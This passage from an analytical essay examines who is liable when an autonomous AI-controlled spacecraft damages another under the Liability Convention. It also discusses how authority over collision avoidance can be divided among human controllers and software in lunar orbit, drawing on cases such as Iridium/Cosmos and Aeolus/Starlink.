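The same question arose on 10 February 2009, when Iridium 33, a working communications satellite owned by a US company, collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, about 785 kilometres above Siberia. The company had bought the launch from Russia, and the rocket had taken off from Kazakhstan. Von der Dunk (2009) concludes in *Too-Close Encounters of the Third-Party Kind* that Russia and Kazakhstan met the definition of a launching state for the American satellite, but that the United States probably did not. Other scholars argue that the company's nationality was enough to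 make the United States a launching state, or that Article VI makes a company's launch count as its government's. Von der Dunk thinks both arguments depart from the literal text.

For the tug, the answer could determine whether the claim succeeds. If the home country is not a launching state, it is not liable under the Convention, however careless its company was. The claim would then depend on the host country, which is liable only for its own fault or that of people for whom it is responsible. The host country could argue that Article VI makes a foreign company the responsibility of the company's own government. If both countries avoid liability this way, the orbiter's country could prove that the company was careless and still receive no compensation under the Convention. It would have to argue instead that the home country broke another duty, such as the duty of due regard.

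If the home country is a launching state, the two countries are jointly and severally liable, so the orbiter's country can claim the full amount from either. If the host country pays it all, it can seek reimbursement from the home country. The Convention lets the two countries agree on how to split the cost, and the host country would be wise to insist on such an agreement before the launch.

Registration could remove much of the doubt about whether the tug's home country is a launching state. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a launching state can be an object's state of registry, so a home country that had registered the tug would find it hard to deny that status. However, the United States had not registered Iridium 33.

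A country with a busy spaceport can also be a launching state of both spacecraft involved in a claim. Von der Dunk concludes that the Liability Convention did not apply to the 2009 collision, because Russia was a launching state of both satellites. By the same reasoning, if the host country had also launched the lunar orbiter, the orbiter's country might be unable to claim against it.

### What counts as fault?

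Neither treaty defines fault. Von der Dunk starts from a legal dictionary and concludes that fault involves a choice, meaning that someone could have acted differently but chose badly, either through carelessness or on purpose.

Applied to the 2009 collision, this has the odd result that any fault would seem to lie with Iridium, whose working satellite had stayed in its proper orbit, rather than with the owner of Cosmos 2251, the wreck that had drifted into its path. Cosmos 2251 had been out of control for about 13 years, so nobody in Russia could have moved it. Iridium could have moved its satellite if it had received a precise warning.

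Iridium also had an excuse, because public US data predicted that the satellites would miss each other by 584 metres, with a margin of error of several kilometres. Russia is also hard to blame for abandoning its satellite, since no rule in the 1990s required it to move a dying satellite out of the way. Neither country made a claim, so no tribunal had to decide who was at fault. *Collision Course* (Mejia-Kaiser, 2009) describes the standard of care for space debris as still evolving, so the same conduct might count as fault today.

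Chatzipanagiotis proposes a more general test for spacecraft that use AI. There is fault if the launching state, or someone for whom it is responsible, did not take reasonable steps to prevent the damage. Binding duties such as due regard come first, and technical standards, voluntary codes and industry practice help show what was reasonable. The state must make its best efforts to reduce the risk, though it doesn't have to prevent every accident. The standard rises with the danger and as technology improves.

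As a minimum, Chatzipanagiotis suggests comparing the software with a reasonable person. If a human operator with a conventional spacecraft would probably have avoided the damage, there was fault. Suppose the tug drifted towards the orbiter for an hour. A human operator would almost certainly have noticed and steered away, so the tug fails the test. But if the orbiter changed course two seconds before the collision, no one on Earth could have responded in time, because a signal to the Moon and back takes more than two seconds. The tug then passes the test, even if good software would have easily avoided the collision. Chatzipanagiotis warns that a human standard may be too low for tasks that machines do better.

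### Whose fault was it?

The tug's software can't be legally at fault. Chatzipanagiotis argues that fault under the Convention concerns the conduct of people and organisations, and that a spacecraft's autonomy doesn't break the link between its operator and the state. There may be an exception if a country's own law recognised an AI system as a legal person.

The orbiter's country therefore has to look for a human mistake, which probably happened long before the collision. Chatzipanagiotis suggests where to look, and the table applies some of these suggestions to the tug, with evidence that might help.

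| Possible mistake | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The engineers trained the software on poor data. | The training data and the engineers' notes on what they left out |
| They tested it too little. | Test reports, especially for satellites that change course |
| The company didn't fix a known flaw. | The software's version history and internal messages |
| The company's staff didn't know the software's limits. | Manuals, training records and warnings |
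| Nobody could intervene. | The design of the radio link and the reasons for leaving out commands |

The orbiter's country could also argue that the home country itself was at fault if officials there licensed the tug without looking at its test results.

If the software came from a supplier in a fourth country, the home country might argue that it isn't responsible for a foreign supplier, and the supplier's government wouldn't be a launching state. The orbiter's country would probably do better to focus on the company's decision to use the software without enough testing.

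### Proving it from the records

The orbiter's country also has to show that the mistake caused the damage. Suppose the company relied on a single source for the positions of other satellites. Chatzipanagiotis cites a warning that one source of orbital data isn't good enough for automating critical safety decisions. According to the tug's log, its software predicted that the tug would pass 3 kilometres from the orbiter.

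Investigators could rerun the same version of the software with the same inputs to check that it repeats the manoeuvre. Then they could add position data from a second source. If the simulated tug now stays clear of the orbiter, relying on one source was probably a cause of the collision. If it still passes too close, they need to look for another mistake.

A test like this is possible only if the company kept the exact software version, all its inputs and any random settings. If the software learned during the flight, investigators also need a copy of what it had learned by then, which might exist only on the tug. Von der Dunk points out that it is virtually impossible to investigate accidents in space on site.

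The company has most of the evidence, and the Liability Convention does not require it to hand over its logs. The home country could solve this in advance by requiring the company, as a condition of its licence, to send copies of them regularly to an independent body.

Even with complete records, the company could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the software would do. Chatzipanagiotis expects this defence to be a serious obstacle, because the damage must be a reasonably foreseeable result of the fault. Taylor Wessing's *AI in orbit* describes it too and warns that it could leave victims without compensation.

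The strength of the defence depends on what the company has to foresee. It probably couldn't have predicted this particular manoeuvre, but a company that relies on one source of position data can easily foresee that its tug might one day pass too close to something. If foreseeing that general risk is enough, the defence often fails. No tribunal has settled the question under the Convention, and *Space Liability*, from the International Institute of Space Law (IISL), calls for clear ways of measuring fault.

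### From a claim to a payment

Only governments can claim under the Convention, so a private company that owned the orbiter would have to persuade its government to act. The government normally has one year from the damage, or from identifying the launching state, to present its claim through diplomats. If the two governments haven't settled after a year of negotiation, either can ask for a Claims Commission, with one member from each side and a chair they choose together.

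If each stage took as long as the Convention normally allows, a decision would come about three and a half years after the collision. It would be binding only if the two governments had agreed to be bound. Otherwise it would be a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

Compensation should put the victim in the position it would have been in without the damage. Nobody is likely to repair the orbiter's solar panel, so the claimant would have to put a price on the loss of half the spacecraft's power. The claim might also include the measurements the orbiter can no longer make, but Li notes that legal writers disagree about whether the Convention covers indirect losses.

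The Convention does not require the tug's company to pay anything. National law and the terms of the licence determine whether the home country can recover the money from the company. The licence might require the company to buy insurance or promise to reimburse the government. The Convention also does not address the personal liability of the company's engineers.

National licensing rules can leave gaps. Von der Dunk found that some countries license their own nationals wherever they operate, while others license activities on their territory. Under the US rules of 2009, a US citizen needed a launch licence even to launch a rocket abroad, but a company that only ordered a launch or operated the satellite did not need one. Satellite operators on US territory needed a separate communications licence, which did not require them to cover international claims. So if the United States had been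 liable for Iridium 33, taxpayers might have had to pay.

The orbiter's country or private owner could also sue in the courts of a launching state. A judge there might be able to examine the company's conduct directly and divide fault among several parties, as the jury did in the Benavides case. But a government can't pursue a claim under the Convention while someone is seeking compensation for the same damage in those courts.

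Because all these routes are uncertain, Chatzipanagiotis expects insurance to be very important, especially policies that owners buy to cover their own spacecraft, which could pay them without proof of anyone's fault. Taylor Wessing warns that while the meaning of fault is so unclear, insurers may charge very high premiums for highly autonomous missions or refuse to cover them.

### Can a government supervise a spacecraft that takes no commands?

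Even before the collision, another country might have objected that nobody was supervising the tug, as Article VI requires. Supervision in Article VI means a government's duty to oversee what a company does, whereas supervisory control means an operator watching a machine. Either can exist without the other. For example, a government might carefully inspect a company whose tug nobody steers.

On one reading, the duty still requires live human oversight of the spacecraft. Martin and Freeland emphasise that Article VI applies even when a company uses AI agents, and write that "Human intervention will undoubtedly be required beyond the initial programming." They don't specify what kind. A strict version of this view requires that someone be able to step in during the flight. The word "continuing" partly supports it, because a government that issued a licence and then did nothing would clearly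 not be supervising.

But the strict version would rule out missions that companies already fly. When ispace's lander descended towards the Moon in 2023, nobody on Earth could realistically have corrected its software in time. Spacecraft also lose contact with Earth when they pass behind the Moon without a relay satellite. Article VI seems unlikely to forbid all of these missions.

The other reading is that licensing, monitoring and reporting are enough. The treaty doesn't specify how a government must supervise, so the home country could check the tug's tests before launch, receive its data during the flight, and require the company to report near misses. Massingham and Stephens argue that governments need ways to monitor and regulate autonomous systems, partly because a company's spacecraft could draw its government into an armed conflict. Their argument supports close monitoring, but it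 doesn't show that someone must always be able to send a command.

The two readings give different answers for different spacecraft:

| Radio link | If supervision means live oversight | If licensing, monitoring and reporting suffice |
|---|---|---|
| The spacecraft can receive commands, but nobody expects to send any. | Satisfied, if someone is watching | Satisfied |
| It sends data but can't receive commands. | Not satisfied | Satisfied, if the government can act on the data |
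| It neither sends nor receives. | Not satisfied | Doubtful |

The tug is in the second row. AstroForge's planned mission without ground commands could be in the first or the second, depending on whether the company keeps an emergency link.

A government can act on a spacecraft's data without steering it. Von der Dunk points out that Russia couldn't move Cosmos 2251 but could have warned Iridium if it had known about the danger, and that failing to do so would have been a serious fault. Similarly, the home country could make the tug's company warn the orbiter's operators, and could refuse to license another tug until the company had fixed the problem.

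The second reading fits the treaty's wording and existing missions better. But if nobody can intervene during the flight, more of the supervision has to happen beforehand. The home country should at least check the tug's pre-authorised limits, such as how close it may come to another spacecraft, and make sure the tug can reach a safe orbit if something fails.

Under Article VIII, the country of registry keeps "control" over the tug. It makes more sense to read this as legal authority, which the country keeps even when no one can send a command, than as the ability to steer. Otherwise, Russia would have legally lost control of Cosmos 2251 as soon as it lost contact, and any country could escape its duties by letting a satellite fail.

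### Voluntary rules and new proposals

The Artemis Accords are a set of principles for civil space exploration that countries began signing in October 2020. *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Uzbekistan's signing on 19 October 2026 brought the number of signatories to 77. NASA's *Artemis Accords* (2020) calls them "a political commitment". They are not a treaty, so ignoring one of their principles does not by itself break international law. Where the Accords repeat a duty from the Outer Space Treaty, however, that duty still binds the treaty's members.

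The Accords leave liability to other agreements, so they don't determine who pays for the orbiter, but they could affect the claim indirectly. On Chatzipanagiotis's approach, voluntary rules help show what reasonable behaviour is. If the home country had signed up to a practice for coordinating nearby operations and then let its company ignore it, the orbiter's country could use this as evidence of fault.

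In June 2025, the European Commission proposed the EU Space Act, which would replace differing national requirements on safety, cybersecurity and sustainability with common rules that bind companies. As of mid-July 2026, the European Parliament had not adopted its first-reading position (Nacimiento, 2026, *EU Space Act*). The EU's space commissioner hoped for an agreement in the second half of the year (Agence Europe, *Member states note progress on Space Act*).

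Member states had not yet settled which activities the Act should cover or how to treat satellites with both civil and military uses, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the member states' draft leaves out providers of collision-avoidance services. If the tug's company had relied on a bad warning from such a provider, the Act might bind the tug's company but not the provider. The Act would be EU law, so it wouldn't change who counts as a launching state under the Convention.

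Li proposes expanding the Liability Convention's definition of a launching state to include countries and companies that control the AI on a spacecraft, and adding new standards of care to make it easier to decide when an AI system's operation was at fault. For the tug, this would close the gap between the home country and the host country, and the company could be directly liable.

Li would also limit absolute liability for damage on Earth. If an AI-controlled spacecraft fell on a house, the launching state would be absolutely liable only if nobody had properly certified the AI. If the AI had been properly certified, the victim's country would have to prove fault. This part of the proposal is harder to defend. Li argues that launches have become safer and that it may be unfair to make a state pay for decisions it couldn't predict. But the people in the house had no more say in the launch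 than Canadians had in the launch of Cosmos 954, and their country would have to show what went wrong in another party's software.

Chatzipanagiotis recommends voluntary rules for space traffic, international safety standards, and detailed agreements between countries that work together, instead of amending the treaties, because governments are extremely reluctant even to discuss new binding rules. Chatzipanagiotis argues that making launching states absolutely liable for damage in space wouldn't help, since both sides in such an accident chose to take the risk.

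The three countries could protect the orbiter most quickly by agreeing before the launch that the home country will pay for any damage the tug causes, and that its company will keep the software records and share them after an accident. They could do this without changing either treaty, because the Liability Convention allows countries to add to its rules by agreement.

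## Can a shared-control framework govern activity around the Moon?

The Liability Convention can help a government claim compensation for a damaged satellite, but it doesn't set out which of two spacecraft should move to avoid a collision. Several countries may soon have crews, robots and software working close together around the Moon, with controllers on Earth. They will need to agree who or what makes each decision, and what happens if that person or program can't make it in time.

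### Control that can move

In *Orchestrating Symbiosis* (2021), Gary Barnhard of the American company XISP-Inc proposes a general framework for dividing such decisions. Barnhard wants systems to have a "mutable locus of control", meaning that control can move between people, robots and software as the situation changes. Barnhard calls this shared control, but the idea also covers traded control.

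A follow-up, Barnhard's *Orchestrating Symbiosis* (2022), describes a model of the system's present state, updated in near real time, and rules for how one state can change into another. Barnhard's *Orchestrating Symbiosis* (2024) adds a utility, which is a score for how good each state would be. Together, these parts could let software compare possible futures and give control to whoever is likely to bring about the best one. A simple way to write this is:

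value of giving control to X = Σ P(future if X has control) × U(future)

For example, suppose a crane at a lunar base is about to lift a container. A safe lift is worth 100 and a dropped container is worth −500. An astronaut would succeed 98% of the time, but using the astronaut's time carries a penalty of 10, so the value of giving the astronaut control is 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 500 − 10 = 78. The crane's software would succeed 96% of the time, for a value of 76. The astronaut should therefore have control. If the crew is busy and the penalty rises to 15, control should move to the software.

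Barnhard's public abstracts include no worked example or test results, and the International Astronautical Federation restricts access to the 2022 manuscript. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how the rules work in detail.

### Whose utility counts?

The crane's decision depends heavily on the figure of −500, which somebody has to choose. This is harder when several organisations are involved. Suppose a company's mine raises dust that spoils the view from an agency's telescope, and running the mine overnight benefits the company by 10 and harms the agency by 6. The mine should run if both count equally, but stop if the agency's science counts double. The mathematics can't determine the right weights, and each side has a reason to exaggerate its losses.

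Barnhard argues that the framework must include "a moral compass based on understanding". A utility can help people apply their values consistently, and writing the scores down lets others challenge them, but the values have to come from people. If the company and the agency negotiate the weights, they have made the moral decision, and the software only applies it. Such a system would meet the tracking condition for meaningful human control only if its scores reflected the reasons that matter to everyone affected, including people who weren't at the negotiation.

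Barnhard also suggests that the framework could change the debate about "p(doom)", the probability that a malevolent artificial general intelligence causes a catastrophe. People would look for the options with "the highest probability of yielding desirable future outcomes" instead of asking how likely doom is. But following this rule could lead them to choose a dangerous option. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of a good outcome and a 10% chance of catastrophe, while another has an 80% chance of a good outcome and a 20% chance of a merely disappointing one. The first plan is better by this rule, though most people would probably prefer the second. To avoid this mistake, people would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe is and judge how bad it would be, so the framework can't replace the debate about p(doom).

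Letting control move between people and software also raises the question of who may move it. If software can take control whenever it calculates that it should, it can override anyone's veto. It would be safer to let the software choose who takes control from an approved list of people and programs, and to let only named people change the list, the scores or the limits.

### Can it be computed in time?

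Barnhard's 2021 abstract calls the general problem, in which any number of objects interact in any number of ways, "typically computationally intractable in any time frame". The 2024 abstract adds that the calculation has to run faster than the situation changes.

The number of combinations to check grows quickly. If ten machines each have five possible actions, there are about 9.8 million combinations. A computer that checks a million a second would need about 10 seconds to check them all, but about 30 million years to look three moves ahead.

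Designers can make the problem manageable by simplifying it. If the computer checks the machines only in pairs, it can look three moves ahead in less than a second, but it could miss a case in which one rover avoids a second by turning into the path of a third.

SpaceX's Starlink satellites solve a narrow version of the problem. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, explains that each satellite predicts its path for the next 48 hours about every ten minutes. It compares the path with a list of nearby objects and changes course if the risk of a collision is too high. The satellite only looks for a safe path for itself, which is a much easier calculation than finding the best future for everyone in orbit.

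### Dividing authority within one mission

NASA's Constellation programme, an earlier plan to return astronauts to the Moon, led to a more concrete method. Alemany, Morse and Easter (2007), in *Control Authority Network Analysis Applied to Lunar Outpost Deployment*, modelled a crew at a lunar outpost, a replacement crew on its way there and a rover exploring elsewhere. They split each decision into seven steps: sensing, summarising, analysing, deciding, confirming, commanding and executing. People or computers, on Earth or in space, could do most of these steps. They used the model to estimate how likely each arrangement was to produce a correct decision in the time available.

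The researchers compared using one arrangement for every decision with choosing the best one for each. Choosing separately reduced the estimated risk of losing the crew or the mission, as expected, because the method picks whichever arrangement scores highest each time.

The model is more informative about what happens when people are busy. Controllers on Earth were almost certain to get each of three decisions right when they could handle them one at a time. When all three arose at once, the controllers gave the most urgent one their full attention and did worse on the other two. Passing those two to backups greatly improved the overall result. An authority plan therefore needs to rank decisions and name both a first choice and a backup for each.

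The best arrangement also changed during the mission. An outpost crew that hadn't operated the rover for months would have lost some skill, so it should rank lower among the backups. But the researchers suggest keeping the crew involved even when a computer would do slightly better, so that the crew can take over later. A system that always maximised the expected value of the next decision could miss this benefit.

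Alemany and colleagues describe their numbers as placeholders and measure time in arbitrary units, so the study can't show which arrangement is safest on the Moon. It also relies on an agreed ranking of outcomes, in which protecting the crew takes priority over scientific results. One agency can impose such a ranking on its own mission, but two rival companies might not agree on one.

A newer proposal, MIDA-VIC, would let several operators work with the same robot in different ways. Jetter and colleagues imagine one person adjusting the robot's motors from a desktop screen while another inspects a 3D map and a third gives the robot spoken instructions. The robot could also ask for help and suggest how much control a person should take. This might suit a control room of specialists, but the proposal has no rule for what the robot should do if two of them give conflicting commands. It is also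 untested, and earlier research found that people using different kinds of display had trouble keeping track of what their teammates were doing.

### Who should unload the lander?

Even people who work on similar missions can disagree about who should have authority. In *Using Virtual Reality to Shape Humanity's Return to the Moon*, Nilsson, Dufresne and colleagues (2023) asked 20 spaceflight experts to collect cargo from a simulated lander, based on one that the European Space Agency (ESA) was designing. The experts discussed who should start the winch that lowered the containers.

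A manager and an engineer favoured the astronauts, who could see whether someone was standing underneath. A scientist and another engineer favoured controllers on Earth, because astronauts have limited oxygen and little time. One of the two astronauts in the study also expected ground controllers to run the operation, but wanted the crew to be able to take over if something broke.

The two sides were concerned about different parts of the job, so a compromise is possible. Controllers could run the winch after an astronaut confirms that the area is clear. The astronaut should also have a stop button, because a container that slipped from the lander's 2.8-metre-high deck would hit the ground in about 1.9 seconds, less time than a signal takes to reach Earth and return.

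Giving the crew authority in an emergency is useful only if they can handle the emergency. Mission Control normally provides specialists, records and tools that a crew of four can't replace. *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) reports on a NASA meeting about faults that are too urgent to leave for the ground but have no established response. At the time, software could help only with problems similar to earlier ones, and people had to handle the others. AI has become far more capable since then, but during a communications gap the crew can use it only if the software and the spacecraft's records are on board.

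### A close call between two operators

On 2 September 2019, ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus had to dodge Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's first internet satellites. ESA (2019) describes how the two operators handled the close approach.

ESA contacted SpaceX on 28 August, when the chance of a collision was about 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX replied that it had no plan to act. The next evening, the risk passed 1 in 10,000, the level at which ESA moves a satellite. It kept rising, and on 1 September ESA sent Aeolus the commands to move. The following morning, Aeolus fired its thrusters half an orbit before the possible collision, to pass 350 metres higher.

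SpaceX's operator hadn't seen the later messages. A bug in the paging system hid them while the estimated collision risk rose to about 1 in 600, according to a company statement quoted in *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*.

The two operators agreed on how much risk was acceptable. In its statement, SpaceX also treated 1 in 10,000 as the industry standard. But they had no rule for who should move once the risk passed that level, and no reliable way to reopen the decision when the forecast changed.

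ESA could plan its manoeuvre because it expected Starlink 44 to stay on course, but it based that expectation on a reply SpaceX had given when the risk was much lower. If SpaceX's operator had seen the new forecast and raised Starlink 44's orbit without telling ESA, the two satellites could have moved into each other's new paths. ESA's head of space safety said "No one was at fault here" and called for clear communication rules and more automation.

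### When both sides automate

Collision warnings are now too common for people to discuss each one by email. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that Starlink satellites made over 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year. SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 to the US communications regulator for the six months to the end of May 2026, about one every 76 seconds.

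Automated collision avoidance works well when only one of the two satellites has to move out of the way. Under an agreement between NASA and SpaceX, that is always the Starlink satellite. NASA announces its satellites' manoeuvres at least 24 hours in advance and doesn't change them. This gives the US Space Force, which checks for possible collisions every eight hours, time to pass on the new paths.

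If both fleets make their own decisions a few hours ahead, each can change course before the other finds out. Hejduk and colleagues describe this as "simply not resolvable" with the usual communication delays. Even making one fleet responsible for dodging doesn't solve the problem, because the other might make an unrelated manoeuvre at the same time.

NASA and SpaceX designed a faster system for Starling, a group of four NASA satellites that also steer themselves. Operators send their planned paths to a central service, which aims to report close approaches within a minute. For each close approach, an operator can claim or refuse responsibility for moving. The status is "none" until someone does either. An operator can have good reasons to refuse, such as a broken thruster or a warning that arrives too late.

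The designers first considered accepting a new path only if it caused no dangerous approach. They found that this would penalise operators who updated their forecasts often, because whoever submitted the latest path would have to change it. They also rejected a central authority that would decide who moves, because operators would have had to reveal private details about their satellites and the authority could not have forced anyone to obey.

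Instead, the service keeps a record, and the agencies that license the operators can check it later. This is realistic, but operators can game it. If one operator has to commit to a manoeuvre 24 hours before a close approach and another can wait until 12 hours before, the second can avoid ever moving by staying silent until the first gives in. Hejduk and colleagues think licensing agencies will have to issue guidance on sharing the work fairly.

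A default rule for which satellite should move could help. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* compares possible rules and finds that moving the lighter satellite uses less fuel and spreads the work more evenly than moving the heavier one.

In an orbital test that NASA describes, Starling accepted responsibility for a close approach through the screening service and then moved away from a Starlink satellite without help. This shows that two automated operators can coordinate if they have an agreed procedure and a working link. Operators around the Moon may have to coordinate without that link.

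### A close approach behind the Moon

Suppose a cargo ship and a mapping satellite, run by different operators, are orbiting the Moon at a height of about 100 kilometres. Each orbit takes about 118 minutes. There is no relay satellite, so both craft lose contact with Earth for the roughly 46 minutes of each orbit when the Moon blocks the signal. Their paths cross at right angles above the middle of the far side, and both will reach the crossing point at 13:00. They will lose contact with Earth at 12:37 and regain it at 13:23.

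At noon, the forecast shows the cargo ship and the satellite passing 5 kilometres apart. At 12:25, better tracking data reduces this to 100 metres, with the cargo ship above the satellite. The forecast could easily be wrong by more than 100 metres, so at least one of them needs to move, and the controllers have 12 minutes to act.

Moving later takes more fuel. If a craft in a nearly circular orbit changes its speed by Δv along its direction of travel, its height t seconds later changes by approximately:

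(2Δv/n) × (1 − cos nt)

Here n is the angle the craft travels around the Moon each second, about 0.00089 radians. The table shows the speed change needed to pass 450 metres higher or lower at 13:00.

| Time of manoeuvre | Minutes before closest approach | Speed change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12:01 | 59 | 0.1 m/s |
| 12:40 | 20 | 0.4 m/s |
| 12:52 | 8 | 2.2 m/s |

The easiest chance to avoid the danger passed before anyone knew about it. The Moon also blocks radio contact between the two craft until late, at about 12:51. From 12:37 until then, neither craft can get information about what the other has done.

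If the cargo ship and the satellite both move up 450 metres, they will still be only 100 metres apart. The operators therefore agree in advance that the craft with the higher predicted path may only move up and the other may only move down. The cargo ship moves first because moving disrupts its mission less, and the satellite is the backup. If both move, they will pass 1,000 metres apart.

Both craft must use the same forecast to decide which is higher. If each used its own latest estimate, both might go up. The agreement requires them to store the shared forecast from 12:30 and use it until they regain contact.

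The table sets out the whole arrangement, including the pre-authorised limits on speed changes.

| Decision | Holder of authority | Deadline | Fallback | Record kept | Party answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the planned paths | Each craft's flight director | 12:00 | The other operator uses the last known path and a wider safety margin. | The paths and the times they arrived | The operator that didn't share |
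| Confirm who moves first | Both flight directors | 12:30 | The cargo ship moves first. | The forecast, messages and replies | Both operators |
| Choose the cargo ship's manoeuvre | The cargo ship's flight director | 12:37 | Its software chooses at 12:40. | Commands sent and received | The cargo ship's operator |
| Move the cargo ship without contact | Its software: up only, by no more than 0.5 m/s | 12:40 | The satellite moves. | Software version, inputs and thruster data | The cargo ship's operator, which approved the limits |
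| Move the satellite as a backup | Its software: down only, by no more than 2.5 m/s | 12:52 | None | Messages from the cargo ship and thruster data | The satellite's operator, which approved the limits |
| Return to normal orbits | Both flight directors | After 13:23, once both agree | Both craft stay on their new paths if these are safe. | Both logs, with matching clocks | Each operator, for its own craft |

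If the cargo ship's thruster fails, the ship can send the satellite a message at 12:51, and the satellite moves a minute later. If the ship has moved but its radio has failed, the satellite receives no message, so it moves too. This wastes fuel but is safe because of the rule about directions.

SpaceX already divides responsibility by time in a similar way for satellites that pass through Starlink's orbits. The other operator is responsible for moving its satellite early on, and SpaceX takes over closer to the approach. SpaceX says this lets both sides reduce the risk of collision without talking each time.

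The table lists an operator as answerable for each decision, even when software makes it. Being answerable is not the same as being to blame. The governments involved keep their treaty duties whatever the operators agree.

A change to the rules should take effect only after both operators have tested and confirmed it, and never while either craft is out of contact. Suppose the satellite's operator updates its software to always move the satellite up, because that saves fuel later, but doesn't tell the cargo ship's operator. Each craft would follow its own instructions correctly, and both would go up.

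### What agreement can and cannot settle

If one organisation owned both craft, it could decide which mission mattered more and order both teams to follow the same table. Barnhard's utility would help most in this case, because the organisation could choose the scores and check afterwards whether they led to good decisions.

Two operators who agree to cooperate can settle almost everything in the table, but they have to bargain over who bears the burden. The cargo ship's operator might agree to move first in exchange for payment or for priority in another orbit. Both operators also need an outside body to keep copies of the logs. They only need to agree on rules that each prefers to having no agreement, even if they don't share a single measure of what is good.

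A third operator that never joined the framework is much harder to deal with. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a close approach in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and one whose operator didn't share its plans. The satellites were forecast to miss each other by about 9,000 metres, but five hours before the approach the other satellite moved, reducing the distance to about 60 metres. SpaceX's tracking system detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned a new path within an hour.

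In this case, slow data seems a greater danger than a human approval step, which SpaceX suggests might have made the response too slow. A person could have spent half an hour reviewing the new path and still left more than three hours before the approach, whereas the next check, on an eight-hour schedule, might have come after it. In the example behind the Moon, however, even a few minutes' wait for approval could be too long.

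Satellite operators often manoeuvre without announcing it. SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months that occurred within four hours of an unannounced manoeuvre, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). Of the other operators whose manoeuvring satellites Starlink encountered in 2026, only about half shared their flight paths.

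The rule that one craft goes up and the other goes down doesn't work with a craft whose operator hasn't agreed to it, because that craft might go either way. The operators of the cargo ship and the satellite can protect their own craft by leaving a wider margin, keeping fuel in reserve and carrying sensors that detect other craft. They can also complain to the other operator's government, but they can't impose a duty on that operator by listing it in their table.

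Operators that protect themselves by moving out of an outsider's way may also reward it for staying outside the framework. According to SpaceX, other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in six months, not counting satellites covered by agreements. SpaceX has an interest in presenting itself as careful, and its satellites move at a collision risk more than 300 times lower than the industry standard, so they often move before other operators would see a need to. Still, an operator that knows others will always move has less reason to share its plans or use its own fuel.

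One way to encourage operators to share their plans is to offer something in return. SpaceX gives operators that share their flight paths free collision warnings based on its own tracking. A lunar service could do the same, but withholding urgent warnings from everyone else would be a poor incentive, because debris from a collision in lunar orbit could also threaten the operators that had shared their plans.
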